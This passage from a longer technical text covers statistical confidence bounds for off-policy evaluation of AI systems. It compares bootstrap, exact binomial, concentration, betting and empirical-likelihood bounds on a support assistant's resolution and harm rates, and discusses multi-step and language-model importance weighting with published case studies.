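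Drawing more records than a dataset contains is sometimes valid. *The Big Data Bootstrap* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2012), from which Nicol and colleagues adapted their proof, uses such draws to save computation. From a million observations, an analyst might take a subset of 3,981 and draw a million times from it with replacement, so that each record appears about 250 times. The analyst uses these draws to find the width of the interval, repeats the process with other subsets and averages the widths. The result is valid because the estimate is based on a million observations. By contrast, the support assistant's estimate is based on 20,000 accepted records, while each BRED replay averages 200,000.

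Kleiner and colleagues also compared their interval widths with the true widths, which they calculated from 2,000 simulated datasets. The same test with a fixed deterministic policy would have exposed the problem with BRED's intervals.

### The effect on the support assistant

For the support assistant, σ is 0.4 and T is 200,000, so BRED's spread is about 0.09 percentage points, but the true standard error is 0.28 points. BRED would therefore put the 95% lower bound on the resolution rate at 0.7985 instead of 0.795.

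Both bounds are above the required 79%, so the error doesn't change the decision here. It would change the decision if the replay estimate were between about 79.15% and 79.47%, because the candidate would then pass with BRED's bound and fail with the ordinary bootstrap's.

If the candidate's true resolution rate were exactly 79%, BRED's bound would wrongly pass it in 30% of logs instead of 5%. At a true rate of 78.8%, the candidate would pass in about 11% of logs instead of 1%.

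BRED's spread does measure how much the resolution rate would fluctuate around a known true rate over 200,000 live interactions. To forecast the rate it will observe, the company also has to account for the error in its estimate of the true rate. The combined variance is (K + 1) × σ²/T, which gives a standard error of 0.30 points.

Nicol and colleagues proposed using BRED to build a "safe controller", which would collect data with the current policy, use it to evaluate small variations on that policy, and adopt one that performs better. This would be less risky than judging the support assistant's candidate from a uniform log. If BRED were adapted to the current policy's randomised log, small variations would have weights close to 1. With E[w²] at 1.1, a nominal 95% interval would still have about 94% coverage. The error would grow with larger changes to the policy.

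### Resampling at the original size

Gould and Pitblado, in *Guidelines for bootstrap samples*, advise users of the statistics program Stata to keep bootstrap samples at the original sample size when computing standard errors and confidence intervals. An evaluator can follow this advice and still give a learning algorithm its full T steps by resampling twice. The evaluator

1. draws T records with replacement from the log, as a stand-in for a fresh log of the same size;
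2. runs BRED on these T records, drawing K·T records from them for each replay, and averages the results;
3. repeats both steps 2,000 times and takes the 5th percentile of the averages as the 95% lower bound.

The outer draw adds the variation between logs that BRED leaves out. The evaluator averages the inner replays so that they add as little variation as possible. For a fixed deterministic candidate with K = 10, a single inner replay makes the interval 5% too wide, and averaging ten reduces this to 0.5%.

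For the support assistant, the nested procedure would give a lower bound of about 0.795, the same as the ordinary bootstrap, so the company should use the ordinary bootstrap, which is simpler. It could also multiply BRED's spread by √10, but this correction requires knowing how the estimate's error depends on the number of records, as we do here. *A Scalable Bootstrap for Massive Data* (Kleiner, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2011) describes the same limitation for methods that resample fewer records than the dataset contains. With a learning algorithm, the evaluator usually has no formula for the correction.

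Van Emden and Kaptein's software package includes BRED, in *R/bandit_offline_bootstrapped_replay.R*. Its "arm_multiply" option, which is on by default, makes the log K times as long. If the candidate is fixed, an evaluator can turn off both this option and jittering, and repeated runs then amount to an ordinary bootstrap of replay. The documentation includes a warning that the method assumes uniform logging, and a note that weighting or doubly robust estimates may make better use of data from a fixed logging policy.

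The nested procedure is worth considering for a learning algorithm, but it takes much more computation. With a log the size of the support assistant's, 100 BRED replays process 200 million records. Running them for each of 2,000 outer resamples raises this to 400 billion. At 100,000 records a second, one processor would need 46 days instead of about 33 minutes. The outer resamples are independent, so 2,000 processors could finish in about 33 minutes. Using fewer inner replays would also help, although a learning algorithm's results may vary so much between replays that a handful isn't enough.

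Resampling twice also makes it easier for the algorithm to memorise cases. An outer resample contains about 63% of the original records, so with 10 actions, each remaining record appears about 16 times in the expanded log instead of 10. The evaluator should compare the average of the outer results with the original BRED estimate. A large gap would suggest that the repeated records are distorting what the algorithm learns.

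Even then, the nested bound accounts only for variation between logs, so if BRED overestimates a learning algorithm's performance, the bound will tend to be too high as well. No theorem guarantees the bound's coverage for learning algorithms, so the evaluator should test the whole procedure on artificial logs for which the algorithm's true performance is known.

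## Bounding rare harms, and bounds that do not need the bootstrap

The support assistant's log contains no harmful accepted records, so the bootstrap's upper bound on the harm rate is zero. With that bound, the candidate would pass any harm limit. Other methods give a usable bound from the same records, and several guarantee coverage at any log size.

### An exact bound on the harm rate

For a fixed candidate, the accepted records are an independent sample of what it would do live. The number of harmful records among m accepted ones therefore has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. The Clopper–Pearson method works directly from this distribution. Its 95% upper bound is the highest harm rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur in 5% of logs. If the count is zero, this rate h solves

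(1 − h)^m = 0.05,

which gives h ≈ 3/m, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three.

With zero harms in 20,000 accepted records, the bound is 1.5 in 10,000. This is above the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the candidate fails. Zero is the lowest possible count, so no candidate could have passed on this log. The company could have worked this out before looking at any outcomes.

Rejection discards data, but it allows an exact bound that holds in at least 95% of logs, whatever their size. When the weights are uneven, weighting makes better use of the log, but the weighted outcomes no longer follow a standard distribution. For a rare harm, an exact bound is usually worth the lost precision.

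The same method works for the resolution rate. With 16,000 resolved cases out of 20,000, the exact lower bound is 0.795, the same as the bootstrap's, so the company doesn't need the bootstrap for either condition.

The guarantee still depends on the conditions checked at the start, including correct propensities and independent customers. It also covers only the harms in the log. If reviewers miss half of all harmful interactions, the company has to show a recorded harm rate below 1 in 20,000 to keep the true rate below 1 in 10,000, which takes twice as many records.

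### How many records a harm limit requires

To certify a harm rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 accepted records with no harms. With 10 equally likely strategies, that takes about 300,000 logged interactions, 100,000 more than it has. A limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million accepted records and 30 million logged ones.

A safe candidate can easily fail this test. If its true harm rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, then 30,000 accepted records contain 1.5 harmful ones on average. At least one turns up in 78% of logs, and the candidate fails. A larger log makes room for a few harmful records:

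| Harmful records allowed | Accepted records needed | Logged records needed (10 actions) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 474,000 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 77,500 | 775,000 | 46% | 99% |
| 12 | 194,000 | 1.94 million | 82% | nearly 100% |

In every row, a candidate with a true rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing. The company has to choose the row before it sees any outcomes. The smallest log is a reasonable choice only if the company expects the candidate to be far safer than the limit requires.

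Collecting more data also exposes more people to possible harm. Each accepted record is a customer who received the strategy that the candidate would have chosen. If the true harm rate were at the limit, 30,000 accepted records would include three harmed customers on average. Using a log doesn't avoid this harm, because it would already have happened during logging.

### Why a guarantee needs a known limit

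The binomial bound works only for equally weighted outcomes that are either 0 or 1. For weighted logs and other kinds of outcome, evaluators can use concentration inequalities, which bound how far a sample average is likely to be from the true mean. These hold at every sample size, but only if the evaluator knows some limit on the values.

Suppose a candidate costs the company a billion dollars in one interaction out of a million and nothing in the rest. Its average cost is $1,000 per interaction. But 98% of samples of 20,000 records would show no cost, just like samples from a candidate that never costs anything. Since the rare loss could be of any size, no finite upper bound computed from such a sample would be safe. If the company knows that no interaction can cost more than $100, it can set a valid bound.

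With importance weights, the limit has to cover the weighted outcome, w·r. In the earlier example, where the bootstrap could miss a harm rate of 1%, the log had 10,000 records and weights could reach 100. An evaluator who knows this maximum weight would use rejection sampling with M = 100, which keeps about 100 records. If none of them shows harm, the exact upper bound is 3%, which is above the true rate of 1%.

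Lower bounds are easier to obtain than upper bounds. A weighted success can't be negative, so a large weight missing from the log could only have raised the average. A valid lower bound therefore doesn't require a limit on the weights, but it does require outcomes with a known minimum. *Improved Offline Contextual Bandits with Second-Order Bounds* (Ryu, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) gives such a lower bound and describes the matching upper bound as nontrivial.

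Waudby-Smith and colleagues get upper bounds with what they call the mirroring trick, which requires that outcomes never exceed 1. To bound harm, the evaluator subtracts a lower bound on the share of harmless interactions from 1. The result is valid without a limit on the weights, but it is far too imprecise for rare harms because, without that limit, the method has to allow for chance variation in the number of matches, which is much larger than the harm rate. On the support assistant's log, the upper bound is about 160 in 10,000 at best.

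### Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein bounds

Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the values. If n independent values lie in a range of width b, their average is V̂, and δ is the allowed error probability (here 0.05), then the lower bound is

L = V̂ − b × √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

On the 20,000 accepted records, b is 1 and the bound is 0.791, so the candidate meets the resolution requirement. On the full weighted log, the values are 0 or 10, so b is 10 and the bound is 0.773, and the candidate fails. Both calculations use the same 16,000 successes. The full log has ten times as many records, which divides the margin by √10, but its wider range multiplies the margin by 10, so the margin is √10 times as large overall.

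Hoeffding's inequality must hold for the most variable outcomes possible within the range, so its bounds are especially loose for rare events. On the accepted records, its upper bound for harm is 87 in 10,000, almost 60 times the exact bound. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) notes that strict intervals are usually too pessimistic in practice, and that people use normal approximations instead.

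Empirical Bernstein bounds also use the observed standard deviation, s:

L = V̂ − s × √(2·ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

The range now appears only in the last term, which shrinks in proportion to 1/n. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) uses this type of bound to evaluate a new policy without running it. For the support assistant, the bound is 0.792 on the accepted records and 0.783 on the weighted log.

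The weighted log can pass if the evaluator computes an upper bound on the failure rate, whose estimate is less variable, and subtracts that bound from 1. This raises the lower bound on the resolution rate from 0.783 to 0.791. The evaluator has to choose between the two bounds in advance, because computing both and reporting the better one would weaken the guarantee.

When the largest weight is unknown or infinite, the evaluator may still know the average squared weight. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) takes this approach because, for policies that draw actions from a bell curve, the weights have tails too heavy for Bernstein bounds. Its bound subtracts

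√((1 − δ)·E[w²] / (δ·n))

from the weighted average when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. On the assistant's log, this gives 0.769. The weaker assumption becomes expensive at high confidence. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% makes this margin about seven times as large, whereas Hoeffding's grows by only about half.

### Bounds designed for uneven weights

A few large weights can make Hoeffding and Bernstein bounds useless, even if nearly all the weights are small. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh addressed this in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Their method reduces every weighted outcome above a threshold to the threshold, then applies an empirical Bernstein bound. The reduction can only lower the average, so the lower bound stays valid without a known weight limit. The evaluator chooses the threshold using a separate part of the data. *Bootstrapping with Models* called this bound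 the state of the art in 2016. But in a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, two newer guaranteed methods gave much narrower 90% intervals.

Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2020), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, derived a bound for the self-normalised estimate. They measured how much the estimate would change if the logging policy drew each record's action again. The evaluator knows the logging policy and so can simulate these draws without knowing how customers would respond.

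The guarantee assumes that exactly one action in each context earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. Kuzborskij and colleagues added this assumption after finding a mistake in the original proof. It suits classification, where each item has one correct label, but not the support assistant, since several strategies may resolve the same case.

In a simulation that met the assumption, with 10,000 records and an effective sample size of 655, the bound was below the true value in all 100 repetitions. It was therefore more cautious than its nominal level required, but when the allowed error was 10% or less, it was still considerably tighter than the three other guaranteed bounds tested.

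Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues (2024), in *Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning*, shrink large weighted outcomes gradually instead of cutting them off. They replace w·r with

ln(1 + λ·w·r) / λ,

where λ is a small positive number fixed in advance. With λ = 0.1, a weighted outcome of 1 becomes 0.95, and one of 100 becomes 24. Let A be the average of these smoothed values minus ln(1/δ)/(λn). The lower bound is then

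L = (e^(λA) − 1) / λ.

If V is the candidate's true value, the ratio (1 + λ·w·r) / (1 + λ·V) averages exactly 1. Because the records are independent, the product of these ratios over the whole log also averages 1. The product is never negative, so it can exceed 20 in at most 5% of logs. The bound L is the smallest number that, substituted for V, keeps the product at or below 20, so L exceeds the true value in at most 5% of logs.

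Sakhi and colleagues compared the bound with others on a dataset of chess endgames. With 256 records, it differed from the true value by 36%, compared with 92% for an empirical Bernstein bound with clipped weights. With 16,384 records, the differences were 3.5% and 14%. In 110 tests of choosing between policies, the policy with the best bound was never worse than the logging policy, but the policy with the best plain estimate sometimes was.

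### Betting and confidence sequences

The product in that argument can also represent a gambler's wealth. The gambler starts with 1 and bets against the claim that the candidate's value is v. After each record, the wealth is multiplied by

1 + λ(w·r − v),

where λ is the size of the bet. The gambler may base λ on earlier records but not on the current one, and has to keep it between 0 and 1/v so that the wealth can't become negative. If v is the true value, the bets are fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality says that the chance of such wealth ever reaching 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 20 is therefore strong enough evidence to reject v at 95% confidence, and the lower bound is the smallest v that the gambler hasn't rejected.

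Any betting strategy that follows these rules gives a valid bound, and better strategies give tighter bounds. The logarithmic smoothing bound is the special case in which the gambler bets the same fraction of the wealth on every record.

The word "ever" in Ville's inequality lets the evaluator recompute the bound after each record and stop at any time. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds L₁, L₂, … that all hold together with the stated probability:

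P(V ≥ Lₜ for every t) ≥ 1 − δ.

An ordinary 95% bound gives this protection only at a single sample size chosen in advance. Suppose the company plans to release the candidate after 30,000 harm-free accepted records but finds one harmful record among them. It then extends the log to 47,400 accepted records, where the earlier table allows one harmful record. If the true harm rate is exactly at the limit, the chance of a false release rises from 5% to 7.6%, and further extensions would raise it more.

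A betting test for harm avoids this problem. After each accepted record, the company multiplies its betting wealth by 1 + λ(h* − y), where h* is the limit of 1 in 10,000 and y is 1 for a harmful record and 0 otherwise. With λ = 1, the wealth reaches 20 after about 30,000 harm-free records, the same number the exact bound requires. But one harmful record cuts the wealth to a ten-thousandth of what it was, which effectively ends the test.

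With λ = ½, a candidate needs about 60,000 records to pass if none are harmful. Each harmful record only halves the wealth, and about 14,000 more harmless records make up the loss. A candidate with a true harm rate of 1 in 20,000 would pass after about 195,000 accepted records on average. A candidate with a rate at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing, however long the test ran.

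Karampatziakis, Mineiro and Ramdas (2021), in *Off-policy Confidence Sequences*, applied betting to weighted logs. They added a second bet on the weights, which should average 1. Nobody can profit from this bet in the long run, but it offsets chance variation in the number of matches, much as self-normalising does. On the assistant's log, the best fixed bet on outcomes alone gives a lower bound of 0.785. Adding the best fixed bet on the weights raises the bound to 0.793, the same as betting on the accepted records alone.

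The second bet requires a known maximum weight because an unexpectedly large weight could make the wealth negative. In 1,000 simulated logs of 100,000 records, with weights of up to 100, coverage approached the nominal 95% from above. When Karampatziakis and colleagues left out the bet on the weights, coverage stayed too high.

The method of Waudby-Smith and colleagues builds on the version without a weight limit. Their example shows why it can be better not to rely on the limit, even when the evaluator knows it. A medical trial might give a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Nearly all the weights for treated patients are then 5, but a bound that depends on the maximum weight has to allow for 1,000.

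They also adapt the method to a single decision at a fixed log size by tuning the bets for that size and taking the highest lower bound reached while processing the log. Both groups describe using confidence sequences to monitor a candidate policy from live logs until the evidence supports switching to it, which they call gated deployment.

The standard betting bound assumes that the candidate's value stays constant. In a simulation by Waudby-Smith and colleagues, the value changed abruptly after 1,000 records, and the bound stopped covering the average value. They provide a different confidence sequence for the average value so far, which is valid however the value changes.

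The best bet size depends on the variance, which is unknown. Ryu and colleagues avoid choosing a size by spreading the initial wealth over all constant betting fractions. After n records, the combined wealth is at least the best fraction's wealth divided by √(π(n + 1)). For the assistant's weighted log, this method lowers the bound from 0.785 to about 0.777.

In return, they can prove that the method's accuracy in choosing between policies depends on the standard deviation of the weighted outcomes. The corresponding result for logarithmic smoothing depends on their average square, which can be much larger. For the related task of learning a policy, *Sequential Off-Policy Learning with Logarithmic Smoothing* (2025) points out that this term remains even if the logging policy is already the best.

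### Empirical likelihood

Empirical likelihood gives bounds that are nearly as tight as the bootstrap's, but its guarantee is only approximate. In *Empirical Likelihood for Contextual Bandits*, Karampatziakis, Langford and Mineiro (2019) consider every distribution of weights and outcomes with an average weight of 1. They keep the distributions that fit the log almost as well as the best-fitting one, and use the lowest policy value among them as the lower bound. These distributions can include outcomes absent from the log, so the method doesn't report a success rate of exactly 100% just because every logged case succeeded.

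The cutoff for "almost as well" comes from a chi-square distribution, which is correct only in the limit of a large log. In tests of 2,400 intervals across 40 datasets, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 97.5% of the time. Intervals from a normal approximation were about as wide but contained it only 91.2% of the time.

The tests also included a Clopper–Pearson interval, which had 99.6% coverage and was typically 2.89 times as wide. It treats weighted successes as a share of the whole log and multiplies the result by the largest possible weight, so it differs from the exact bound on accepted records described above. On the assistant's log, this version would give a lower bound of 0.790 on the resolution rate instead of 0.795.

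Kuzborskij and colleagues got less favourable results for empirical likelihood. In their simulation, its lower bound was very close to the true value on average but varied so much that coverage fell below the nominal level when the allowed error was small.

The danger is clearer when harms are rare. With no harm in 20,000 accepted records, empirical likelihood gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 0.7 in 10,000, and the upper end of its two-sided 95% interval is 0.96 in 10,000. Both are below the limit of 1 in 10,000, so the company would release the candidate under either. But a candidate exactly at the limit would produce no harm in 20,000 accepted records about 14% of the time, so the false release rate would be about 14% instead of 5%. The approximation is unreliable despite the 20,000 records because the expected number of harmful records is only two.

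### The bounds on the support assistant's log

The table compares the bounds at 95% confidence. The requirements are a resolution rate above 0.790 and a harm rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Method | Guaranteed at this log size? | Resolution rate: accepted records | Resolution rate: weighted log | Harm: upper bound per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | No | 0.795 | 0.795 (self-normalised) | 0 |
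| Exact binomial | Yes | 0.795 | – | 1.5 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 0.791 | 0.773 | 87 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | 0.792 | 0.783 | 4.3 |
| Kuzborskij and colleagues' self-normalised bound | No: several strategies may resolve a case | – | 0.755 | – |
| Logarithmic smoothing | Yes | – | 0.785 | 166 (mirrored) |
| Betting, with bets on the weights | Yes | 0.793 | 0.793 | 1.5 |
| Empirical likelihood | No | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.7 |

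The betting figures use the best fixed bets for this log. A team would have to choose its bets without knowing the results, so it would usually get slightly looser bounds.

Only the bootstrap and empirical likelihood give upper bounds on the harm rate that fall below the limit, and neither method has a guarantee at this log size. The company should use the exact binomial bounds, since its candidate is fixed and its accepted records all have equal weight. If the weights were uneven, a betting bound with a known maximum weight would be a better starting point for the resolution rate. For harm, the company should either collect a larger log whose size is fixed in advance or use a betting test as new records arrive.

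## Long interactions and free-text outputs

So far the support assistant has made one choice per record. Many systems make several choices before anyone knows the outcome, and a language model makes one for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. The importance weight of such a record is the product of the weights at its H steps:

w = w₁ × w₂ × … × w_H.

Suppose each conversation had three replies, the assistant drew a strategy at random for each, and the candidate again always made the same choice in the same context. Replay would accept 1 conversation in 1,000, or 200 of the 200,000. If 80% of those were resolved and none involved harm, the lower bound on the resolution rate would be about 75% and the upper bound on harm about 150 in 10,000. The candidate would fail both requirements by a wide margin.

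### How quickly the log runs out

A candidate that chooses at random loses records more slowly, but it still loses most of them. In the earlier four-action example, the largest weight is 2.8 and the average squared weight is 2.08. If the same choice recurs independently at every step, both numbers are raised to the power of H. For 200,000 logged conversations, this gives:

| Steps per conversation | Accepted by rejection sampling | Effective sample size by weighting |
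|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71,000 | 96,000 |
| 3 | 9,100 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 1,200 | 5,100 |
| 10 | 7 | 132 |

At ten steps, the effective sample size computed from the log will usually be higher than 132. The candidate would take its most likely action all ten times in 2.8% of conversations, but the logging policy takes that action all ten times only about once in a million. About 83% of logs this size therefore contain no such conversation, and without these very large weights the formula typically gives about 280. If repeating the same action ten times drives customers away, neither those logs nor a bootstrap of them can show it.

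Weights multiply only over the steps where the two policies differ. If the candidate changes one reply in a ten-reply conversation and keeps the logging policy for the other nine, the effective sample size is the same as for a single choice. Small changes at every step are also manageable. With an average squared weight of 1.1 per step, 200,000 ten-step conversations have an effective sample size of about 77,000.

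### A sepsis policy supported by about two patients

A bootstrap interval can look convincing even after the weights have collapsed. Pei, Bo and colleagues report such a case in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*. Every four hours, a language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight treatments for a patient with sepsis, each combining a dose of intravenous fluid with a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. A second model then picks the proposal with the best predicted long-term outcome, favouring proposals on which its two internal estimates roughly agree.

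The team evaluated this policy on the hospital records of 500 patients kept out of training, with nearly ten decisions per patient. Survival counted as +1 and death as −1, with a small discount for longer stays. The doubly robust estimate was 0.881 for the new policy and 0.667 for the clinicians, a gain of 0.214 with a bootstrap 95% interval of 0.091 to 0.300. The policy would have passed a release rule that required only a lower bound on the gain above zero.

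But the effective sample size was only 1.9, and one patient accounted for two thirds of the total weight. The team had already limited each step's weight to between 1/20 and 20, which changed the weight at 47% of steps. The estimate was almost the same without the limits, at 0.877, but it relies on the same patients and models.

Pei and colleagues computed the interval by resampling the 500 patients 500 times while holding the fitted models fixed. These were a model of the clinicians' choices, which supplied the propensities, and three value models, which predicted how patients would fare under the new policy. The interval therefore leaves out how much the models would have changed with different training patients. Refitting the value models in each resample would have captured some of this variation, but it would have required training 1,500 of them for each policy.

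The team also kept the number of deaths the same in every resample. With 76 deaths among 500 patients, chance variation in the death count alone would give an average outcome a 95% margin of about ±0.06, but the published interval for the clinicians' value is only ±0.024.

The value models alone give a gain of 0.118. The other 0.096 comes from the weighted corrections. These become less reliable with each step as the weights multiply, and survival is known only at the last step, where they are least reliable. Pei and colleagues consider agreement between the doubly robust estimate and the value models more informative than either alone. But the doubly robust estimate also uses the value models, so the two can share an error.

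Results for other policies suggest how unreliable the corrections are. A simple neural network trained to copy the clinicians should have done about as well as they did, and the value models' estimates for the two were almost equal. The doubly robust estimate for the copy was −0.481, with an interval from −0.819 to 0.896. For a policy that chose treatments at random, the estimate was −1.498, below the minimum possible score of −1.

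Pei and colleagues concede much of this. They say that knowing the new policy's exact action probabilities makes off-policy evaluation possible but not precise, and that their intervals don't include the variation from retraining the models. They add that unrecorded clinical factors may have affected the estimates, and they don't present the estimates as treatment effects or changes in mortality. They call for a prospective evaluation before any clinical use.

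They handled overlap more carefully at a second hospital, with 571 patients. They blended each new policy with a model of the local clinicians' choices, using the most ambitious blend that kept the effective sample size above 10% of the validation patients and gave no patient more than 10% of the weight. The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the blended policy would not pass the release rule. This result is better supported than the first but doesn't refute it, since the blend was a milder policy and the patients were sicker.

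### Judging one turn at a time

An evaluator can avoid multiplying weights over a conversation by evaluating each turn separately, taking the conversation up to that point as given. Ozolcer and Bae did this for their health coach, so each weight covered only the coach's choices of tool use and reply length in that turn. They capped the weights at 50, and the cap affected at most 0.29% of them.

That is about one turn in the 350 they logged, but a single turn with a weight of 50 would carry about an eighth of the total weight. The effective sample size therefore still needs checking when the clipping rate is low. The propensities were also uncertain. The system hadn't recorded them, so Ozolcer and Bae estimated them with a model whose predicted probabilities for the tool choice were off by about 16 percentage points on average.

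They bootstrapped whole sessions, of which there were only 23. The policy that always called a tool scored 0.304 on their combined measure (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), and the policy that never did scored 0.044 (95% interval −0.045 to 0.198). Resampling sessions also treats two sessions with the same user as independent, but resampling users would leave only seven units to draw from.

Evaluating single turns also doesn't measure a policy's long-run value, which Ozolcer and Bae say they don't claim to estimate. A coach that called a tool at every turn would soon be having different conversations from those in the log, and the log doesn't show how users would rate the fifteenth tool call in a row. In the pilot, ratings fell from 4.36 out of 5 in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth, while tool use rose to 70% of turns and then dropped to 26%.

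For the support assistant, this method could certify a change to one reply per conversation, as long as the outcome is measured for the whole conversation. It couldn't certify a policy that changes every reply.

### Replacing the weights with a fitted model

Fitted Q evaluation, the method behind the sepsis study's value models, estimates the value of a long interaction without multiplying weights. The evaluator works backwards:

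1. fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the last context and action;
2. average its predictions over the candidate's action probabilities, which gives a value for each last context;
3. use these values as the outcomes to predict from the context and action one step earlier;
4. repeat until the first step, and average the values of the first contexts.

If there are few enough contexts to list in a table, Wang and colleagues give the estimate's variance in large logs as

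(1/n) × sum over steps h of E[ρ_h² × Var_h].

Here ρ_h is how often the candidate would reach a given context and action at step h, divided by how often the logging policy did. Var_h is the chance variation in what follows. The contributions of the steps add instead of multiplying. In the ten-step example, if the candidate reached each context about as often as the logging policy did, ρ_h would be the weight for one step, and the log would be worth roughly 96,000 conversations instead of 132.

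This gain requires the recorded context to contain everything in the past that affects the future. For a text conversation, the full context is the entire exchange so far, which is almost never repeated. If the model uses all of it, ρ_h is again a product over all the earlier steps. If the model uses a summary, the summary can omit something that affects the future.

There are several ways to bootstrap a fitted model. As Wang and colleagues recount, Hanna and colleagues combined the ordinary bootstrap with fitted models of the environment and with weighted doubly robust estimates, but didn't prove that the intervals' coverage converges to the correct level. Kostrikov and Nachum resampled single steps and did prove a guarantee, provided that the data cover the relevant contexts and actions well enough. In 2021 Hao and colleagues found that resampling single steps can misrepresent the error,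 so they resampled whole episodes. They ran fitted Q evaluation on each resampled dataset and proved that the coverage approaches its nominal level for linear models.

Wang and colleagues generate new episodes instead of resampling old ones. The evaluator

1. estimates from the log how likely each next context is after every context and action, and which rewards follow;
2. simulates as many episodes from this fitted model as the log contains;
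3. computes the estimate on the simulated episodes and subtracts the policy's value in the fitted model;
4. repeats the simulation many times and uses the spread of these differences to set the interval around the original estimate.

Because the evaluator needs only single steps to fit the model, this method can also use incomplete episodes. It can join steps from different episodes to simulate sequences that nobody observed in full. Wang and colleagues prove that the coverage approaches the nominal level as the log grows. Their off-policy estimate treats the mix of first contexts as known, so a company that estimated the mix from its log would have to account for the uncertainty in that estimate.

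Evidence on coverage in finite logs is limited. In Abdelwahed and colleagues' small Mountain Car test, lower bounds from fitted models failed at close to the intended rate. Wang and colleagues report tighter intervals than existing methods in most of their simulations, which used two small artificial environments where the recorded context contained everything relevant. These tests measure how well a bootstrap handles limited data, but not what happens when the model has the wrong form.

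Suppose the assistant sends two replies and picks each at random from two options. Conversations are resolved 80% of the time, but only 40% of the time when the assistant links to a help page and then asks the customer to restart the device. The candidate always uses that combination. If the fitted model leaves out the first reply when predicting the result of the second, it will average over both first replies and predict 60%. With 200,000 conversations, a bootstrap that refits the model every time will give a 95% interval of about 59.7% to 60.3%, far from 40%, because every refitted model has the same omission. Simulating new conversations from the model wouldn't help, because the simulated customers would have that omission too. Weighting over both steps would use the 50,000 matching conversations and give about 40%.

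### Weights for whole replies

A language model's reply is a long sequence of choices, even in a one-turn conversation, and its weight is the product of its tokens' weights. Suppose the new model makes each logged token either 10% more likely or 10% less likely than the old model did, equally often and independently. The average squared weight per token is only 1.01, but these factors multiply over the reply. A log of 200,000 replies therefore has an effective sample size of about 74,000 if each reply is 100 tokens long, 1,400 at 500 tokens, and about 10 at 1,000 tokens.

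Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using replies from a copy that was ten updates out of date. The effective share of the data collapsed, a few replies came to dominate the updates, and the model's accuracy fell sharply. A new release usually differs from its predecessor by far more than ten updates. Huang and colleagues also note that the two sets of probabilities can differ even when the copy is up to date, because the software that generates replies and the software that trains the model compute them differently.

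Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N replies, allows a way around the tokens. In *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues calculate the weight from the reply's rank. If a share F of the model's replies to the same prompt score lower, and ties are negligible, the weight is

w = N × F^(N−1).

The evaluator can estimate F without knowing token probabilities by generating more replies to the prompt and counting how many score lower. The weight can't exceed N, and its average square is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. At N = 256, replies in the top 1% receive 92% of the weight, and the formula gives an effective sample size of 31 for a log of 3,973 prompts, close to the team's measurement of about 25. At N = 512, the team measured about 10, and only 0.5% of prompts had any weight.

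The team then tested whether nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy at N = 256. They used three language models, two scoring models and 500 simulated logs for each combination. The intervals came from a normal approximation rather than a bootstrap.

| Estimator | Coverage across the six combinations | Width of the interval, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting | 92% to 95% | 63 to 74 |
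| Doubly robust | 75% to 90% | 13 to 36 |
| Fitted reward model alone | 0% | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The weighted intervals covered the true value almost as often as intended but were too wide to be useful. The doubly robust intervals were narrower but missed the true value up to five times as often as intended. Coverage was worst where the intervals were narrowest. This is probably because the fitted model predicts most replies well, so the estimated spread depends on rare mistakes with large weights, and many logs contain too few of these mistakes.

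The fitted reward model was wrong by 1 to 10 points, and its intervals were far too narrow to reflect this. The intervals had zero coverage in all six combinations from N = 4 upwards. Intervals from two reward models that the team trained independently of the scoring model also had zero coverage at N = 256.

Schweisthal and colleagues also used a bootstrap to choose N. They computed lower bounds on the improvement over N = 1, adjusted them for comparing several values of N, and chose the value with the highest bound, or kept N = 1 if no bound was above zero. Their bootstrap multiplies each record's deviation from the average by a random number instead of redrawing records. For one pairing of language and scoring model, every larger N they considered lowered accuracy, so choosing any of them was a false release.

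Picking the highest doubly robust estimate led to a false release in 73 of 100 simulated logs. The bootstrap bound reduced this to 14, still well above the nominal 5. When the team also allowed N = 512, the number rose to 33. Bounds from plain weighting led to only one false release at the original range of N, but they also held back good candidates. With a better scoring model, the plain weighting bounds captured 0.4 points of an available gain of about 3, compared with 2.2 for the doubly robust bounds.

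Other kinds of candidate have no such formula. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) avoids token probabilities by comparing the meaning of replies. It starts with human ratings of an older model's replies and a set of unrated replies from the new model. An embedding model turns each prompt and reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. The method weights the rated replies so that, as a group, they lie as close as possible to the new model's replies. The estimate is the average score that automated judges give the new replies, plus a weighted average of the judges' errors on the rated ones.

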